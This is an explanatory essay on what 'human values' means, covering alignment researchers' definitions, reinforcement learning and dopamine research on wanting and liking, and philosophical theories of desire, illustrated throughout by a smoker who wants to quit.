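# From the mechanisms of desire to reflectively endorsed values

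## Two meanings of "values"

In psychology, economics, ethics and lately artificial intelligence, "human values" means what people care about. The phrase commonly refers either to everything a person wants or to what she would say she values, perhaps after some reflection. These often coincide, but they differ for a smoker who wants a cigarette, also wants to quit, and says that health matters to her. Her values in the first sense include the cigarette as well as quitting and health, while in the second sense they include health but almost certainly not the cigarette.

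Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's learning algorithms, distinguished two meanings of "human values" in answer to a question on an online forum, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* (2022). The reward system is the set of circuits whose signals drive learning about what to pursue. The questioner wanted the best mechanistic account of how human values emerge from it, partly because engineers might one day build an AI on similar lines. Byrnes replied that "human values" could mean everything a human "wants / desires / prefers", or what the person would say if asked for their deepest values, possibly with a condition such as "if they had time to reflect" or "if they were sufficiently wise". He thought most people mean the second, but he had heard at least a couple of researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI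 systems act in accordance with human values, use the term for wants in general.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory uses the word "values" very widely. As summarised in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), values are influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and particular contexts activate. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and learning strengthens whatever thoughts led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. The result is a lasting pull towards the friend's company. By this standard, the smoker's pull towards a cigarette after lunch is also a value, whatever she thinks of it.

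Byrnes called the question about wants the easier one because it is directly about brain algorithms. Whether the smoker wants a cigarette, what triggered the desire and what learning produced it are facts about her nervous system, even if nobody can yet measure them well. Answering the question doesn't require deciding whether the craving is good.

On his account, finding out what she would say her deepest values are takes two steps. The first is philosophical and settles which scenario defines her values, including who asks her, when, and what she has had the chance to learn or think over. The second is to work out what she would answer in that scenario, which depends on her brain's algorithms because her brain produces the answer. If she says "my health" to her doctor at nine in the morning and "a bit of fun" to a friend at midnight, neuroscience might one day fully explain both answers,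 but that would still leave open which of them, if either, gives her values.

Byrnes pointed to another answer in the thread, by Lukas Gloor, for the plainest meaning of "values", which is what people describe as their values when asked. Gloor thinks human values are under-defined in many places. People have deep-seated needs and many strategies for meeting them. Sometimes a strategy hardens into what he calls a life goal, an objective that a person identifies with and pursues for its own sake, apart from the need that first made it attractive. Along the way, people have a lot of freedom in how they describe their options. Gloor's example is someone who could spend a weekend cosily at home or on a ski slope. Once they choose skiing, "warm and cozy" becomes "lazy and boring", and being cold and tired becomes a chance to train resilience. He concludes that whether a given pull is a bias or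 a fundamental value depends on the person's other motives and self-image, rather than being fixed in advance.

The smoker can redescribe her cigarette in the same way. She can see it as the one real break in her day or as a relapse, and the values she reports will depend in part on which description she has settled into. Gloor argues from introspection and everyday examples, which make it plausible that people partly construct the values they report but don't show how often they do.

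### Values as what people bring about

A third proposal in the thread defines human values as "the properties of the states of the universe that humans tend to optimize towards". To optimise towards a state is, roughly, to act in ways that make it more likely. This definition can be applied without knowing what anyone is thinking. The proposer expected these tendencies to follow from people's wants and stated values, together with facts about how people act on them and some sociology, because groups do most of the large-scale reshaping of the world.

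A reply tested the proposal on two cases. In one, fishers who are each trying to feed a family drive the fish to extinction, though none of them wants that. Economists call this a social dilemma, which CORE Econ's *Climate negotiations* defines as a situation where individuals acting independently for their own ends reach a worse outcome than they could have reached by acting together. Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground, and an extra day at sea earns a crew 3 but thins the stock, which reduces every boat's earnings by 1, including its own. Each crew gains 2 by going out, whatever the other nine do, but when all ten go out, each earns 3 and loses 10. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, gives the real example of Georges Bank, off New England, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their earlier level, according to news reports in 1989.

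If values are the states people tend to bring about, these fishers value an empty sea, which seems wrong about every one of them. Defining values this way confuses how the fishers' actions combine with what they care about.

In the other case, which involves no crowd, two brothers are addicted to cigarettes and both want to quit. One eventually does, while the other fails at every attempt and smokes for the rest of his life. If we judge their values by the states they bring about, the brothers have opposite values about smoking. Yet both want cigarettes, both want to be rid of them, and both would say so, which suggests that their values are similar. The brother who failed may have wanted to quit just as much, though a sceptic could deny it. He may have a harder job, a spouse who smokes, or a body that takes withdrawal badly. The smoker in the opening example may or may not manage to quit,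 and it would be odd if her values today depended on the outcome.

The proposer agreed that in both cases "human values" better fits what people say they want, and that "values" may be a poor name for the third concept. But the proposer still thought the gap between what people say and what they bring about was worth studying, and gave two examples. One is that people's actions often have the net effect of spreading their genes, though few would name that as their aim in life. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* tests whether spreading genes is nonetheless a human value by imagining an offer to kill you now and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to promote your inclusive genetic fitness (the spread of your genes through your own offspring and your relatives') as much as possible. The essay rejects the offer. Most readers will presumably do the same, and if so, they don't value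 the state that evolution shaped their behaviour to favour, at least not above staying alive.

The proposer's example of religious tolerance is harder to set aside. Many Western countries now value tolerance, but in the proposer's admittedly simplified history, it began as a way out of wars in which each side wanted to crush the other. If asked for their deepest values, the combatants would not have said "tolerance", and quiet thought might not have changed their answer. The proposer concluded that if values are what people state on reflection, that reflection may have to include dealing with other people and with the world, sometimes in ways a person would not endorse at the outset. So the third candidate fails as a definition, but the example gives reason to doubt how much a person can find out about her values by thinking alone.

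### Facts, norms and measurements

Philosophers call a claim descriptive if it reports how things are, and normative if it concerns how things ought to be or what counts as good, correct or mistaken. "She smokes ten a day" and "she says that health matters to her" are both descriptive. "After a month of reflection she would say that health matters more to her than smoking" is less obviously descriptive, but it is still a prediction about what a person would do, even though it may be impossible to check. "Her craving is a mistake and her concern for health is what she really values" is normative, because to say this is to set a standard and judge one of her motives by it. Philosophy enters Byrnes's account here, because what she would say in a given scenario is a matter of fact, but choosing that scenario as the one that reveals her real values is a normative decision.

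A further, normative question is whether what the smoker values is good. The essay *Human Values ≠ Goodness* warns against defining either term by the other. It argues that outside mathematics nobody can choose what a common word means. People who announce a private definition keep using the word in its ordinary sense and bring in intuitions that the definition does not support. The warning also applies to defining values as wants. If a researcher defines "values" as every motivational pull in the brain and later writes that an AI should respect human values, readers will take this as a recommendation that seems plausible for the smoker's concern for her health but much less so for her craving.

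Anyone who studies values, or builds something that responds to them, also has to operationalise the concept, which means specifying an observable procedure to stand in for it. For the smoker, one could count the packets she buys, give her a questionnaire and record how high she ranks health, or show her the medical evidence and ask a month later what she wants for herself. Each procedure measures something well, but counting packets may put smoking near the top of her values, while the questionnaire will probably put it near the bottom. A researcher who picks a procedure for convenience has therefore already made an assumption about what her values are.

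One contributor to the forum thread preferred not to choose yet, arguing that people are so confused about values that a precise definition adopted now could steer later thinking in ways nobody intends. A better understanding, the contributor argued, would probably divide values along lines nobody has thought of. Until then, the contributor was content to describe values loosely as the cognitive processes that make a possible future seem more or less desirable. That is reasonable for someone trying to work out what the brain does, but less helpful for someone who has to write the questionnaire.

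Getting from a smoker's craving to her values raises several questions, each with competing answers. The first is whether a desire is the pull towards the packet, the pleasure she expects from smoking, or a belief that smoking would be good. Another is how to infer her preferences, meaning how she ranks her options, from choices that addiction may have distorted. She wants a cigarette but also wants not to want one, which philosophers call a second-order desire, so there is a question about which of her desires are her own. If she fills in a questionnaire, her answers may be honest but mistaken, and it is unclear how much weight to give them. Finally, if her values are what she would say after ideal reflection, with better information and clearer reasoning, the questions are which improvements are allowed and what to do if different ones lead her to different answers.

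### How alignment researchers use the word

Much of the research whose stated target is human values doesn't address these decisions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on AI value alignment to find out what they took values to be. They started with four heavily cited papers on training language models and other systems from human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and dropped papers that used "value alignment" only in passing. Two team members then read each remaining paper and answered questions such as whether it defines or describes value, whether it treats values as measurable, and whether it takes values to be preferences or principles.

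They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, but 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% started from principles. Openly or implicitly, 87% relied on maximising a utility function, a score that a system tries to make as high as possible. Only about one paper in ten named a particular group of people whose values it meant.

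The two readers agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, was only 0.221. Kappa does run low when one answer dominates, as "no" does here, but the readers still differed on about a quarter of the papers, and the team did not settle every disagreement. It is therefore safer to say that "most" papers do not define value than to cite the exact 79%, since a little over half of the sample would remain even if every disputed paper were removed from that 79%. Readers agreed more often on measurability (88.8%), on preferences against principles (85.5%) and on utility maximisation (84.2%). They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, so the finding that 53% treat them as static deserves little weight. The team describes overall agreement as around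 85%, though the fifteen figures it lists average about 70%.

The choice of sample also affects these figures. In training from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of outputs, and the model learns to produce the kind they preferred. Papers that cite the founding work on this method are likely to discuss preferences and involve maximising something, and Smart and colleagues concede that this makes the figure for utility maximisation unsurprising. So the 82% and the 87% describe one large research tradition and may not hold for other work on AI and values. The sample explains the missing definitions less easily, because the team had kept only papers in which values were a central concern.

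A review of a different sample found a similar problem. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) searched a database of computer science publications up to November 2023 and analysed 172 papers. They found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing, even though their screening favoured papers that attempted one. This is only supporting evidence, because they were assessing definitions of "value alignment" rather than "values", and one person did the coding.

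Researchers who do not define values usually use preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this practice and traces it to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. In the simplest form it describes, an AI system aligned to one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, describes the same assumption behind most AI systems deployed at scale, that a system which behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values. Some developers have been more careful. Smart and colleagues quote the team that trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to follow instructions, which wrote that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its own labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.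 The assumption fails even for one person using one product, as the smoker's case shows. A shopping assistant built to satisfy her preferences would reorder her cigarettes if it learned from her purchases, and would stop if it learned from what she says about her health.

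## Motivation in the brain

The smoker did not always want a cigarette after lunch. The packet once meant nothing to her, and her first cigarette may well have tasted foul. Experience changed that. The most developed account of how experience changes what we want is reinforcement learning, a theory of how animals and machines learn from the consequences of what they do. It explains simple pursuits fairly well, but it is much less certain how a brain gets from simple pursuits to an aim such as staying healthy.

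### Reward, value and policy

Reward is the signal that drives such learning. Innate circuits in the brain determine what triggers it, so sugar on a hungry rat's tongue produces reward without any training. For a machine, a designer decides what triggers reward, for example by tying it to the score in a video game.

A value function gives each situation, or state, an estimate of all the reward that will follow from it. For a state s, it estimates the total

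V(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the longer it takes to arrive. A policy is the rule that links states to actions: in this state do that, or do it with a certain probability. "Value" here means a forecast of reward, which is much narrower than what people mean by their values.

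A learner cannot wait for the whole total to come in. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, gets round this by comparing one forecast with the next. When the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way, it computes a prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms are what s turned out to be worth, judged one step later, and the last is what the learner had expected. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

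V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

where the learning rate α (alpha) sets how far it moves.

Let s be the sight of the packet and s′ the first puff. Suppose the smoker's brain already gives the puff a value of 1 and the packet a value of 0. Seeing a packet delivers no nicotine, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and V(s) rises from 0 to 0.45. Next time the error is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45, and V(s) rises to 0.675. The steps shrink as V(s) approaches 0.9, where the packet fully predicts the puff and the error is zero. Meanwhile the end of lunch, which regularly comes before the packet, starts to gain value from it. In this way something that carries no reward of its own can become worth pursuing.

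In many versions of the theory, the same error also trains the policy. If a positive δ follows reaching for the packet, the learner becomes more likely to reach for it again in that state. Researchers call the component that learns values the critic and the component that learns the policy the actor.

### What dopamine signals

Brains seem to contain something like δ. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague on macaques. They recorded midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. Most of these neurons fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for one appeared, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived. In the equation, the error δ is likewise positive in the first case, negative in the second and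 zero in the third.

The evidence that dopamine causes learning comes from an effect called blocking, since a match between firing and a formula shows only a correlation. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone added to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. When researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during this kind of training, the rats did learn about the redundant cue. Inhibiting the neurons had the opposite effect, like a negative error. With these experiments and many replications of the firing pattern, it is well established that some dopamine neurons carry a signal close to δ in simple tasks and that changing the signal changes what an animal learns. The pattern is clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, to the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the front of the brain.

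It is far less clear that these neurons signal only δ. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of dopamine release in rats learning that one neutral cue predicted another, before either had been linked to food. There was no reward or value involved, so every term in the equation was zero, yet dopamine release correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues. It later correlated with errors in predicting reward as well. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dopamine signal for errors in predicting actions. Both findings suggest that dopamine helps a brain learn about more than how good things are.

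A more direct challenge concerns the learning rate. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and got 50 pairings a day, while the other waited 600 seconds and got six. The widely spaced group began licking in anticipation after 8.8 trials on average, compared with 94 in the other group, so both needed about the same total training time to learn. This contradicts the usual assumption that more pairings in the same time produce more learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 3.6 trials in the widely spaced group and 36 in the other. Learning also scaled this way when the cue was followed by a mild shock instead of a reward.

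The smoker's example used an arbitrary learning rate (α) of 0.5, and standard models also treat α as a free parameter. Burke and colleagues found that it grows in proportion to the time between rewards. One could add this rule to a temporal-difference model, but the model itself doesn't predict it. Burke and colleagues prefer a retrospective account, in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes one such model, in which dopamine signals how strongly an event seems to have caused a reward, and memory for possible causes lasts longer when rewards are further apart.

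Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving toward a new paradigm that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference framework or abandon it. The dispute is about the learning algorithm, and on any of these accounts, a cigarette packet that reliably comes before nicotine becomes attractive.

### Habits and goals

Suppose the smoker has a throat infection that makes every cigarette taste vile. If she still reaches for the packet after lunch, she may be pursuing a goal or only repeating a habit. Psychologists use outcome-devaluation experiments to distinguish the two in rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for a particular food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by following the food with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing,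 so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant.

A rat with moderate training typically presses a lever less once the food it delivers has lost its appeal. The rat must be using its knowledge that the lever brings that food, along with how appealing the food is now, and psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. After long training, rats often keep pressing at close to their old rate, which indicates a habit. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of habit is a model-free learner, which stores the value of an action and can revise it only by taking the action and experiencing the result. The counterpart of goal-directed behaviour is a model-based learner, which keeps a model of what leads to what and can work out that the lever is no longer worth pressing without pressing it again.

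This division makes it harder to infer what people want from what they do. A smoker who reaches for a packet out of habit may not currently want a cigarette, and an observer can't tell whether she does by counting how many she smokes. Dopamine is involved in more than habits, however. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that devaluing a food immediately reduces the dopamine error response to it, which a purely stored value could not explain.

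### Wanting and liking

Devaluation experiments rely on an outcome losing its appeal, but they reveal little about how the brain registers the loss. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career on that problem, and his main finding is that appeal has separable parts. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) distinguish "liking", "wanting" and learning. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something. "Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or a cue for it. Learning associates cues with rewards. The quotation marks signal that "wanting" in this sense needs no conscious wish or plan.

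Researchers can measure "liking" and "wanting" separately in animals. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter or far too salty. Researchers use these reactions to measure "liking", and use approaching, sniffing and working for a thing to measure "wanting". In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson write that large and robust brain systems that include dopamine generate "wanting", whereas "liking" depends on smaller, more fragile systems and does not need dopamine. They explain addiction as an excessive amplification of "wanting", so a smoker could feel a stronger pull towards cigarettes over the years while enjoying them no more than before, or even less.

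Berridge and Robinson (1998) went further in an earlier review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, denying that dopamine mediates either pleasure or the learning of rewards. Their claim about pleasure has held up better than their claim about learning, which is hard to reconcile with the later stimulation experiments on blocking. Dopamine could, however, drive both learning and "wanting".

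If "wanting" is more than a stored prediction, a change in the body should be able to change it without any new learning. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes a similar proposal from the 1980s by the psychologist Frederick Toates, that a learned cue interacts with bodily state just as food does. The smell of a bakery, for example, would be more tempting to a hungry person. Hunger is a poor test of this idea because every animal has eaten while hungry and could have learned the cue's value in that state, so a good test needs a bodily state that the animal has never been in.

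Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found one in salt deficiency, which laboratory rats on ordinary food do not experience. They ran the experiment in four steps:

1. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a pulse of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater then flowed into the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever predicted sugar and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.
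2. After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave injections that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage, leaving the rats with a strong appetite for salt by the next day.
3. The salt lever appeared again, but no salt followed. The rats had therefore never tasted the solution as anything but disgusting.
4. Only afterwards did the rats get the salt solution itself, to check whether they now liked it.

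The first time the salt lever appeared in the third step, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. The sugar lever was no more attractive than before and the control lever still drew almost no interest, so the rats had not become keener on levers in general. When the salt came, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had retasted the strong solution.

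A stored value could not have produced this result. If training had left V(lever) at, say, −1, it would still have been −1 when the lever first reappeared, and the rat should have backed away. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's pull at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned about the cue with the animal's current state. The finding is less of a problem for model-based learning, since a rat that knew the lever meant salt could have judged salt by how much it needed salt at the time. But the rat had no memory of enjoying the solution, so that judgement had to come from its bodily state.

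The experiment has limits. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. Evolution has also probably prepared rats to seek sodium when they need it, so other desires may not reverse as cleanly. Dopamine's role is also uncertain. A marker of neural activity rose sharply in dopamine-related regions when rats with a salt appetite encountered the lever, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce rats' appetite for salt. The results may be compatible, since that study tested appetite for salt itself, not for a cue. Still, the behavioural finding is firmer than any claim about which chemical causes it.

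### From drives to abstract aims

People pursue goals such as being a good parent or qualifying as a lawyer, and often put them ahead of food and sleep, even though the body has no sensor for reaching them. The accounts of how this happens draw on the experiments above, but each is a conjecture about the whole process, and no experiment has yet shown which is correct.

Byrnes offers the most explicit mechanism. *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* describes a "thought generator", which proposes thoughts from a learned model of the world, and a separate system that gives each thought a valence, a positive or negative motivational charge. If the valence is positive, the thought stays and any action it contains is likely to happen. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and produces another, partly at random. Byrnes compares this to a bacterium that keeps swimming while things go well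 and tumbles in a new direction when they don't.

Valence belongs to thoughts, not activities. Someone may find the thought "keeping my New Year's resolution" appealing but not "that loud, cold, smelly gym", and which of them comes to mind affects whether the person goes to the gym. Valence also differs from pleasure. Someone who is cold will climb the stairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the climb, because the thought that motivates her includes the sweater.

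*[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* traces the charge ultimately to innate drives, circuits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem that mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. Byrnes thinks there are probably hundreds of these drives, including social ones such as the hypothesised drive behind what he calls Approval Reward. When no drive is marking a thought as good or bad, the brain uses a learned guess based on the valence of similar thoughts in the past. Valence also spreads. If opening an app often leads to a pleasing notification, opening the app becomes appealing, and the same can happen between two thoughts that merely tend to follow each other. After enough steps of this kind, the idea of "justice for the oppressed" can move a person to act, even though no circuit in the brainstem represents justice.

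Innate drives are therefore not goals. A goal such as getting out of debt consists of learned concepts, and no gene could contain the concept of debt. A drive only produces a signal under certain conditions, and learning links that signal to whatever concepts the person has acquired from experience.

Much of this fits the experimental evidence, especially the spread of value from outcomes to the things that predict them. But Byrnes says that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should feel almost tautological, so it cannot be evidence for the model. The claims that could turn out false are that one signal does all of this, that it operates by keeping and discarding thoughts, and that every charge traces back to an innate drive. He supports these claims mostly with everyday examples and an analogy to known learning algorithms.

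#### Language and older drives

A competing hypothesis holds that values are mainly linguistic concepts that people take from their culture. People who are fed, warm and safe rarely encounter strong innate rewards, so those rewards cannot guide their behavior for most of the day. Their brains have also absorbed an enormous amount of talk about what is good, fair or shameful, and have learned to predict it, much as a language model learns from text. On this view, a person with nothing pressing to do acts on her idea of what someone like her should do. The reward system later attaches valence to concepts such as "honest" or "healthy", partly because other people praise conduct that fits them.

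This would explain why certain opinions tend to be held together. If everyone around a person mentions two causes together, the concepts move closer to each other in her mind, and some of her warmth towards one passes to the other, even if they have no logical connection. The hypothesis's proponent admits that it goes well beyond the neuroscience and expects many of the details to be wrong.

The main objection is that older drives persist even when people have enough food and shelter. Evolution also had to produce drives for status and reproduction, and a comfortable life leaves plenty of room for those. The critic also suspects that people's stated values are partly whatever spreads well from person to person, and that a doctrine can spread by exploiting a deeper feeling such as compassion. The reply is that people do have a drive for status, but they satisfy it through the values of those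 around them, by piety in one place and by wealth in another.

The two sides are closer than they first appeared, since both accept that culture supplies much of what people say they value and that an older drive can supply the motivation. They still disagree about how much of a person's values would remain if only the verbal part were kept. The smoker learned to say that health matters, but she may mean that she wants to see her children grow up. The answer for her could be quite different from the answer for someone who picked up the phrase from a poster.

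#### Influences that depend on context

Shard theory counts any learned, context-dependent influence on decisions as a value, and holds that what a person values depends on her particular history of rewards. Suppose someone tests positive for COVID and spends a miserable week isolating alone. She may later be reluctant to take a test, although she has no objection to testing in general. Shard theorists would count this reluctance, which would ordinarily be called an aversion, as a small value or a fragment of one.

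Byrnes could accept nearly all of this, since his valence guesses also come from past experience. The two accounts differ in emphasis. Byrnes describes a single signal that evaluates whatever thought is present, while shard theorists describe many learned pulls, each with its own triggers, and expect a person's aims to be only as consistent as her experience made them. People do behave as if they had different priorities at work, at home and in a bar, but this only weakly supports shard theory in particular, because the other accounts in this section also predict it.

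#### Reward as progress towards a goal

All of these accounts begin with reward and try to derive aims from it. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield do the reverse, deriving reward from aims. They start from what they call the reward paradox. Reinforcement learning treats reward as something the environment gives the learner, but an animal in nature gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth.

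Their answer extends an old theory of bodily needs. An animal keeps track of its current state and of a desired state, or setpoint, along several dimensions such as hydration and satiety. If θ (theta) is the current state and θ* the setpoint, the distance between them on two dimensions is, in one simple version,

D = √[(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + (θ₂ − θ₂*)²]

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. Take an animal that is 4 units short of water and 2 short of food, so that D = √20, or about 4.47. A unit of water brings D down to √13, about 3.61, for a reward of 0.87. A unit of food brings it down only to √17, about 4.12, for a reward of 0.35. The thirsty animal drinks. As it drinks, each further unit of water is worth less, so the model yields diminishing returns without needing a separate assumption.

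Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new setpoints for things such as money, moral worth or professional standing. A student who decides to become a lawyer adopts a goal and then values studying because it brings her closer to it, rather than searching every possible future for the most reward. Some brain-imaging evidence is consistent with this. In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, and activity in a neighbouring region tracked the imbalance itself. However, the rules of the game rewarded balance, and both animals were ultimately a means of earning money. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary, and it does not show that the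 brain handles career or moral goals in the same way as the imbalance in the game.

Juechems and Summerfield also accept that some behaviour has nothing to do with setpoints. Animals keep eating after food has reached the stomach by tube, and people take an extra bite of dessert when they are full. The deeper difficulty is explaining where goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they promise, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. A wish to climb a mountain is not innate in the way that bodily setpoints may be. They mention that goals may grow out of simpler needs or come from friends and advertising, but say they do not know how people arrive at their goals. Byrnes avoids the circle by proposing innate drives, but nobody has demonstrated that his answer is right.

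### Does the brain use a common currency?

A brain choosing between a restaurant meal and a theatre ticket must compare things that have little in common. A popular view in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make economic choices, is that the brain converts both options to a single scale, a "common currency", and picks the one that scores higher. The best-known support comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, where single cells respond to the value of an offered drink regardless of its flavour. Byrnes's model makes a similar but broader assumption. He calls valence the "ultimate currency" of everything a brain treats as good or bad, and pictures it as one number for each thought.

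Juechems and Summerfield doubt that the brain reduces things to one scale so early. They suggest that it keeps water, food, warmth and social standing on separate dimensions and decides according to the greatest need. People and animals tend to prefer a mixture to a large amount of one thing, which supports this view. Their distance formula does produce a single number, but that number measures a particular animal's progress at a particular moment, so a glass of water has no fixed value for the brain to store.

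Hayden and Niv argued more radically in 2021 that the brain may not compute a common-currency value at all. It could instead learn a policy, which links situations to actions, by directly strengthening the links to actions that turned out well, without first scoring the options. A rat that learned this way would reliably choose juice over water. An economist could assign numbers to juice and water that describe the rat's choices, but those numbers would not cause them.

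Recordings from value-tracking cells do not refute this by themselves. Experimenters usually estimate what an offer is worth to an animal from its choices, then look for neurons whose activity rises and falls with the estimate. A cell that tracked attention or readiness to act could show the same pattern. But a system of bare links between situations and actions does not easily explain the behavior of the salt-deprived rats, which went straight to a lever that every previous trial had taught them to avoid. The rats somehow reassessed the lever, though not necessarily on a scale that also covered sugar.

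If the brain uses a common currency, a good enough instrument could in principle measure how strongly the smoker's brain favours a cigarette over her health at a given moment. Otherwise, her brain may settle each choice as it comes, and the ranking an observer infers from those choices may not exist anywhere in her brain.

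## Theories of desire

Even a complete account of the smoker's brain would not settle which part of the process is her desire for a cigarette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will probably make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges it a good idea. Most theories identify the desire with one of these effects and treat the others as its usual accompaniments. Because all of the effects are present in Nora, she wants tea on any of these theories, but the choice of theory matters for the smoker, who may reach for a cigarette that she no longer enjoys and thinks is bad for her.

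### Dispositions to act

The most widely held theory explains desire as a disposition to act. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", but the theory doesn't require trying, since people can want a mango and stay at home because the shop is too far away. A disposition to act isn't enough by itself, because a woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering, and she doesn't want to stutter. Michael Smith therefore adds belief to the definition. In his version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. In Robert Stalnaker's similar version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

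The theory is attractive mainly because it explains why we cite desires to explain actions. Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that such an account describes desire by what it does together with belief, and requires no particular feeling. Someone who goes to the dentist without enthusiasm still wants healthy teeth. Because the account includes belief, it also distinguishes desires from habits, much as the devaluation experiments do. If the smoker reaches for the packet regardless of what she believes will result, Smith's definition gives no reason to say she wants a cigarette.

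Belief can cause action in the wrong way, though. Dennis Stampe imagines a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought unnerves him so much that he serves that way. He had a disposition to do what he believed would produce a double fault, but he didn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, since causing double faults is not the function of the player's belief.

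Warren Quinn's radio man is a harder case. He turns on every radio he sees that is off, though he isn't after music or news and expects to get nothing from it. On Smith's definition he wants the radios on, but Quinn thought this bare disposition gave him no reason to turn them on. Lenman (2018), in *The Primacy of the Passions*, holds that value ultimately comes from desire, but he finds such a desire odd and arbitrary because people normally expect to like what they want. He also thinks a desire deserves little attention unless it is fairly strong, lasts a while and fits the person's values and ideals.

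A defender of the action theory can accept all this and say that the radio man has a desire that doesn't matter much. That seems to me a correct reading of the theory. But if desires can matter this little, a list of everything a person wants will include items that reveal almost nothing about what she cares about.

Some desires also seem unconnected to action. A person might want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. The action theorist can call these wishes rather than desires, or insist that they involve some disposition to act, though a reasonable person would rarely act on it.

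### Pleasure and the Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson pressed this last difficulty with the Weather Watchers, imaginary beings who are rooted to the ground and care deeply about the weather. They hope for sun and feel glad when it comes out, but they can't do anything about it and have no disposition to try. Strawson thinks they still have desires. He adds that a neurological injury might leave a person in a similar condition. If such a patient were delighted whenever her children visited and miserable when they left, it would be strange to deny that she wanted them there.

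The pleasure theory fits these cases. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. If the radio man feels nothing either way, he has no desire about radios.

The difficulty is that pleasure seems to result from desire. Nora enjoys getting her tea because she wanted tea, and a cause can't be the same thing as its effect. *Pleasure and Desire* describes a related view, that pleasures are experiences a person wants to have or continue, as the dominant one among philosophers. Anyone who explains pleasure that way can't explain desire in terms of pleasure without circular reasoning.

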